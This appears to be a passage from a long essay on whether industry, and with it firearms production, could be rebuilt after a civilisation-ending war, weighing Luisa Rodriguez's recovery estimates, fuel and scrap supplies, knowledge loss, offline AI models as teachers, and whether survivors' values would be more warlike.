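The fifty-year row is much less certain. The United Nations experts wrote of 50 years "or more", so a dry, well-sealed depot might still contain good ammunition two generations after it was locked. Such a depot would be worth fighting over, because a ruler who captured it could have a big advantage for a few campaigns.

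After 200 years almost every factory cartridge would be useless, and weapons would depend on what people could make for themselves. They would still have little reason to use stone, because the ruins would contain far more iron and steel than medieval smiths had. Much of it would be rusty but workable, and hammering it into a spearhead is among the simplest jobs in metalwork. Armies would return to level 1 only if they came from groups too small or isolated to support a single smith.

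## Whether lost industry could be rebuilt

If every country lost its arms factories, armies would still be fighting with muskets and swords 200 years later only if nobody had restarted a factory by then. In a draft written between October 2019 and April 2020, Luisa Rodriguez tried to estimate how long a restart would take. She posted it more than two years later and warned that parts were likely to be substantially wrong.

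Rodriguez deliberately imagined a collapse so severe that survivors lose farming as well as industry and have to hunt and gather. Like Karim Jebari, she was confident that farming would return, within years if the climate allowed it, but she was less sure about industry, which has arisen independently only once.

### A second industrial revolution

Rodriguez treats industrialisation as a matter of luck. Once people farm, they have the same small chance of industrialising every year, so the chance that they have done it within *t* years is

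1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the average wait. The first time, it took roughly 10,000 years. For her best guess, Rodriguez assumes that half of all "re-run" histories would have got there by then. She puts the average wait at about 10,000 years, with a 90 per cent chance that it falls between 500 and 30,000. For her pessimistic guess, she assumes that we were lucky and that only a tenth of histories would have industrialised so soon. The average wait is then about 90,000 years.

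The best guess contains a small error, which matters little next to the ninefold gap between her two guesses. If the average wait is 10,000 years, 63 per cent of histories industrialise within that time, not half. For half to do so, the average would have to be about 14,400 years.

She then asks how much faster the survivors would be than the first farmers.

| What would be different | Speed compared with the first time |
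|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but plenty of leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge from memory, books and ruins | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying all the low figures gives about 2.7, and multiplying all the high ones gives 90, so Rodriguez expects recovery to be 3 to 90 times faster than the original. Dividing the average waits by 90 and by 2.7 gives recovery times of 100 to 3,700 years for the best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years for the pessimistic one.

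Most of the estimated speed-up comes from institutions and values, a figure Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the total would be a factor of between 0.5 and 9, so a second industrial revolution might take nearly twice as long as the first. But her figure for knowledge looks much too low. People who had books on steam engines, and rusting engines to take apart, would surely save more than half the time it took to invent them. Her final range may therefore be reasonable even if her reasons for it are wrong.

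The range also leaves out luck, because Rodriguez divided only the averages. Applying the same speed-up to her full best-guess range of 500 to 30,000 years gives 6 to 11,000 years. Nobody could go from the first harvest to steelworks in six years, but the formula allows it because it makes industrialisation as likely in the first year as in the ten-thousandth. In practice, people have to build mines, furnaces and machine tools in roughly that order.

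### What the 97 to 99.99 per cent means

Rodriguez concludes that humanity would have a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovering. She gets this by treating recovery as a race against natural extinction, for example from an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption. Her figures fit the standard formula for such a race. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 870,000, the chance that industry comes first is

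1 ÷ (1 + *m*/870,000)

An average wait of 100 years gives 99.99 per cent, and one of 30,000 years gives about 97 per cent.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall derived the extinction rate in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). They reasoned that the genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years, which would be unlikely if natural disasters often wiped out species like ours. At a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is only 10 per cent, so the true rate is probably lower. A stricter argument, which uses only the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, rules out with near certainty any rate above 1 in 14,000 a year. At that higher rate, Rodriguez's pessimistic odds fall to between 32 and 93 per cent.

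These odds count only natural extinction as failure. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee about dangers our ancestors didn't face, such as nuclear or biological war. In Rodriguez's model, a society that survives long enough always industrialises, which assumes that Hoyle was wrong to claim it would lack the fuel.

A high chance of eventual recovery is also a poor guide to the weapons of the next war. On Rodriguez's best guess, the chance that nobody has industrialised after 200 years is e^(−200/*m*), where *m* is the average wait in years. This chance is 14 per cent if the average wait is 100 years and 95 per cent if it is 3,700. Her estimate also doesn't apply if one country keeps its steelworks, because other countries could then buy machines and hire engineers from it, much as Japan did from abroad when it first industrialised in the late nineteenth century.

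### One example and a warmer climate

The Industrial Revolution happened only once, and one case is not enough to judge how much luck it required. Rodriguez describes Northern Song China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, as having nearly industrialised. Its number of registered households nearly tripled between 980 and 1101. If Song China could have industrialised, Britain's industrialisation was probably not a fluke, but nobody knows whether China could have.

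For GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead asked historians whether lost industry could be rebuilt. David Christian thought that people were more or less bound to start using fossil fuels eventually, since they can pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. Joel Mokyr thought that Europe's scientific culture was unusual, and that without it nobody would ever have developed antibiotics, computers or nuclear reactors. These examples would matter less to whether later armies could make rifles, which predate all three.

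Beckstead guesses that full recovery from a war that killed half the world's people is significantly more likely than not, but he isn't sure. He compares humanity to a sapling that loses 40 per cent of its branches in a storm. An owner who knew almost nothing about saplings couldn't be sure it would still become a great redwood. The Second World War is a poor guide to such a war because it killed at most about 4 per cent of the world's people.

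By the time she posted the draft, Rodriguez had become more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming might make farming harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years. *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes MacAskill as finding it hard to see how even seven to ten degrees of warming could lead directly to collapse. This doesn't fully address Rodriguez's worry about farmers who have lost industry, because MacAskill is writing about a world that still has it. But a war that destroyed most industry would also end most emissions, so if it happened in the next few decades, the survivors would face much less warming than seven degrees.

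### Fuel for furnaces

Hoyle thought a second industrial revolution would fail for lack of coal and oil. Rodriguez points out that a single American mine, North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018. That was double Britain's output in 1850, a century into its industrial revolution. The mine is on the surface, so survivors wouldn't need deep shafts and pumps.

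The mine's coal lies under a thick layer of earth and rock, which the owners remove with enormous machines, and getting it to most of the people who might use it would require railways. It is also a soft coal that makes poor coke, the fuel of most blast furnaces. Survivors near the mine could heat homes and run steam engines with it, but they would need another fuel to smelt iron.

Charcoal would do. Lewis Dartnell, who supervised Rodriguez's draft, recommends it because people can make it wherever trees grow, and Brazilian companies still smelt iron with it today. The limit is land. Suppose that a tonne of iron takes 0.7 tonnes of charcoal, that each tonne of charcoal takes four tonnes of dry wood, and that a hectare of forest grows five tonnes a year. A tonne of iron then needs the yearly growth of

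0.7 × 4 ÷ 5 = 0.56 hectares

At that rate, making a million tonnes a year, less than half of Britain's output in 1850, would take 5,600 square kilometres of managed forest. Survivors would want some of that land to grow food.

Charcoal probably couldn't support another age of railways and skyscrapers, but it could easily support a rifle factory. A rifle weighs about four kilograms, so 100,000 of them contain 400 tonnes of metal. Even if nine-tenths of the iron were wasted, 22 square kilometres of forest would supply enough charcoal.

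Rivers and wind could supply electricity. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. That is a little more than one European's total energy use and barely half of an American's. Windmills therefore wouldn't restore modern life, but they could run the lathes in a workshop. During the war in Bosnia, civilians built floating generators from car alternators and other scrap.

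Hydropower could also help with ammunition, the weak point of any workshop arms industry. From 1905, Norwegian factories used hydropower to make nitrates, an ingredient of explosives, by passing air through an electric arc. The process wasted a lot of power, but a country with big dams and few other factories might have power to spare.

Vehicles are the hardest case. Wood gas can drive a truck, but the trucks would compete with the furnaces for wood. Growing crops for ethanol takes even more land, and Rodriguez calls the area needed to keep one car running "immense".

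### Scrap, ores and a very good screw

Survivors wouldn't need to smelt much iron at first because they could reuse existing steel. The world has roughly four tonnes of steel in use per person. If a war and famine left 1.7 billion people alive, each would have nearly 20 tonnes. Much of it would rust or lie buried in rubble, but thick beams and rails would last for generations.

Mining has depleted other metals much more than iron. Copper ore mined in the nineteenth century often contained several per cent metal, while today's ore typically contains well under 1 per cent. But much of the copper from the rich ores is now in wires and pipes that survivors could strip from the ruins.

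Survivors couldn't get everything they needed from scrap. Rodriguez notes that most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur has gone. Survivors would have to heat pyrite (fool's gold) to get sulphur for sulphuric acid, which they would need to make explosives and fertiliser. Natural rubber comes from a few tropical regions, so tyres and seals would require long-distance trade.

Precision might be an even bigger obstacle. A lathe needs a long, accurate screw to guide its cutting tool. Craftsmen spent two or three centuries improving the first ones, but anyone with a good screw can use it to cut many more. One undamaged lathe could therefore save survivors centuries of work. In the 1980s, a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. This is encouraging, although he already knew the trade and had access to hardware shops.

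Rodriguez thinks farmers with good tools and crop rotation could each feed five other people. That would leave plenty of workers for mines and factories. But she says survivors might not get that far, because farmers who grow barely enough to eat can't risk a harvest on a new method, even one that would double the yield, so the population would stay small and poor.

### When the last trained people die

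An engineer who is 25 when the war ends might teach for another 40 or 50 years. After that, survivors would have only what engineers had taught or written down. Rodriguez expects recovery to look much harder if it takes longer than a human lifetime.

Many books would survive. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and about 700,000 are in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries.

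Since the first atomic bombs, governments and scholars have worried about whether lost industry could be rebuilt. After the Second World War, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked the university's librarian about burying microfilm copies of the most important books around the country. The librarian planned for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped the idea because news of it might cause panic and libraries in small university towns would probably survive anyway.

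Books preserve facts better than skills. Builders mostly stopped making concrete after the fall of Rome and didn't fully master it again until the nineteenth century, although they could still inspect the Pantheon. A manual can give the temperature at which steel hardens, but a smith judges it by the colour of the metal, and learns to do so by practising beside an experienced smith and ruining many blades. If Henrich is right, small groups lose such skills fastest. Radio would help by letting scattered groups teach one another, and receivers can be improvised. Prisoners of war in the 1940s built them from razor blades, pencil graphite and cigarette-pack foil.

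### AI models as teachers

An AI model might give some of the help that a teacher can give and a book can't. A beginner whose furnace keeps going out could answer the model's questions about the smoke and get a suggestion to try. Several companies publish models that anyone can download and run offline. People have downloaded the most popular ones millions of times, so some copies would probably survive almost any war.

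The hardware depends on the size of the model. The memory it needs, in gigabytes, is roughly

billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

where the parameters are the numbers that store what the model has learned. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. One with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, which means a server or several linked machines. The bigger model would know far more about obscure subjects such as making primers for cartridges, so the survivors who most needed expert advice might have only the weaker adviser.

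Power is a smaller problem. A laptop that draws 50 watts for four hours uses 200 watt hours, and a 100-watt solar panel can supply twice that on a sunny day. Under heavy soot the panel would produce much less, but a hand-built water wheel with a car alternator would supply enough.

Computers wear out, although their chips can last for decades. Those on the Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, ran for more than 45 years, although a memory chip on Voyager 1 failed in 2023 and engineers had to move the software stored on it. Modern chips have much smaller parts and may not last as long. Batteries, fans and capacitors usually fail sooner than chips. The industry standard for consumer solid-state drives requires a worn drive to hold its data for only a year without power, but a lightly used one usually keeps it much longer.

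Suppose a town has 100 working laptops and loses a tenth of them each year. It has about 35 after ten years and 4 after thirty. The laptops would then run out at about the same time as the prewar engineers died. AI wouldn't give survivors much more time to pass on technical knowledge, but it could help many more people learn in that time. The best use of a surviving model might be to ask it every question people can think of, test the answers and copy the good ones onto paper.

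Models need testing because they make mistakes, and a mistake about how to dilute acid can blind somebody. Hobbyists already run models on laptops, phones and tiny single-board computers, often alongside an offline copy of Wikipedia, which fits on a cheap memory card and is easier to check than a model's answers. Using a model to rebuild industry would be harder than running it offline, and there seems to be no published experiment in which beginners, cut off from the internet and from shops, tried to build a working machine shop with a model's help. Such a trial would cost little and teach us more than further argument.

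### Collapse after collapse

Rodriguez thinks that the Earth has enough resources for one recovery or a few, but perhaps not for many. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated societies that collapse repeatedly over 1,000 years. They ran ten imagined futures 200 times each. In every future, a society uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate and collapses when the stock is empty or when a random disaster strikes. Three terms describe what happens next:

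- The recovery delay is the number of years after a collapse in which the society neither grows nor uses resources.
- The recovery fraction is the share of its original resources that it has when the delay ends.
- The duty cycle is the share of the 1,000 years in which it is active, meaning that it has any resources at all.

Blanco and colleagues assumed the delay and the fraction for each future based on its imagined government and economy. They say these values "are not based on empirical observation". The simulation produced duty cycles ranging from 0.38 to 1.

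The lowest duty cycle belongs to a low-impact society called "Living with the Land", and simple arithmetic nearly reproduces it. The society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It waits 100 years and restarts with a tenth of its resources, or 60 units, which last 24 years. Then it collapses again, and so on. Over 1,000 years it is active for

240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years

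If a society restarted with 80 per cent of its resources, it would be active for about 700 years. This is why the researchers found that the recovery fraction and the rate at which a society uses resources were the two strongest influences in most futures.

The model assumes that recovery always comes when the delay is over, so it can't be used to judge whether lost industry would return. It also doesn't measure what an active society can make. In "Living with the Land", only a fifth of technology survives each collapse. With the published starting values, technology stays below a fifth of its starting level after the third collapse, yet the society still counts as active whenever it has resources. A society could therefore have a high duty cycle and still be limited to muskets for centuries.

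Blanco and colleagues suggest that governments could raise the recovery fraction with "recovery kits" of essential knowledge and with stores like the Svalbard seed vault in Norway, which holds more than a million samples. They add that survivors would first have to find a kit and understand it. If they could not, the kit would not shorten the delay, even though the knowledge had survived.

### Whether the rebuilders would be more warlike

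Whether people fought before they had rebuilt their industry would depend partly on their values. *Odds of recovering values after collapse* separates the chance that technology recovers from the chance that good values recover once it has. For the saying about sticks and stones, the values that matter most are the ones people hold before they rebuild their industry.

Beckstead warns in a GiveWell post that a catastrophe could stall or reverse social progress, especially if it hit open societies hardest and left authoritarian ones relatively stronger. MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, expects people after a catastrophe to be "less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial". That is plausible, but he gives little evidence for it.

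OscarD replies that a nuclear war would devastate Russia and China as well as the United States and Europe, and that the places likely to suffer least, such as Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, are unusually democratic. Ruthless people might do well at first by looting, but communities that cooperate would probably outlast them over several years. Overall, OscarD expects values about as good as today's, with a lot of uncertainty.

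Some historical evidence supports this. According to *Democratic Resilience*, societies in which more people took part in decisions tended to recover better from disasters such as large volcanic eruptions. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* suggests that a fairly humane, non-violent culture might emerge again even after a very deep setback. But according to the paper, this would probably happen as civilisation matures, which could be too late to prevent wars in the first few centuries.

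Cooperation inside a community doesn't guarantee peace with its neighbours either. A town that shares its grain and organises a night watch is also well prepared to raid the next town. OscarD counts about four places where democracy arose independently: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois of North America and Tlaxcala in Mexico. Athenian citizens voted to invade Sicily, and Tlaxcala fought the Aztecs for decades. The Iroquois nations made a lasting peace among themselves, but in the seventeenth century they fought long wars against their neighbours with muskets they couldn't make and had to buy from Dutch traders.
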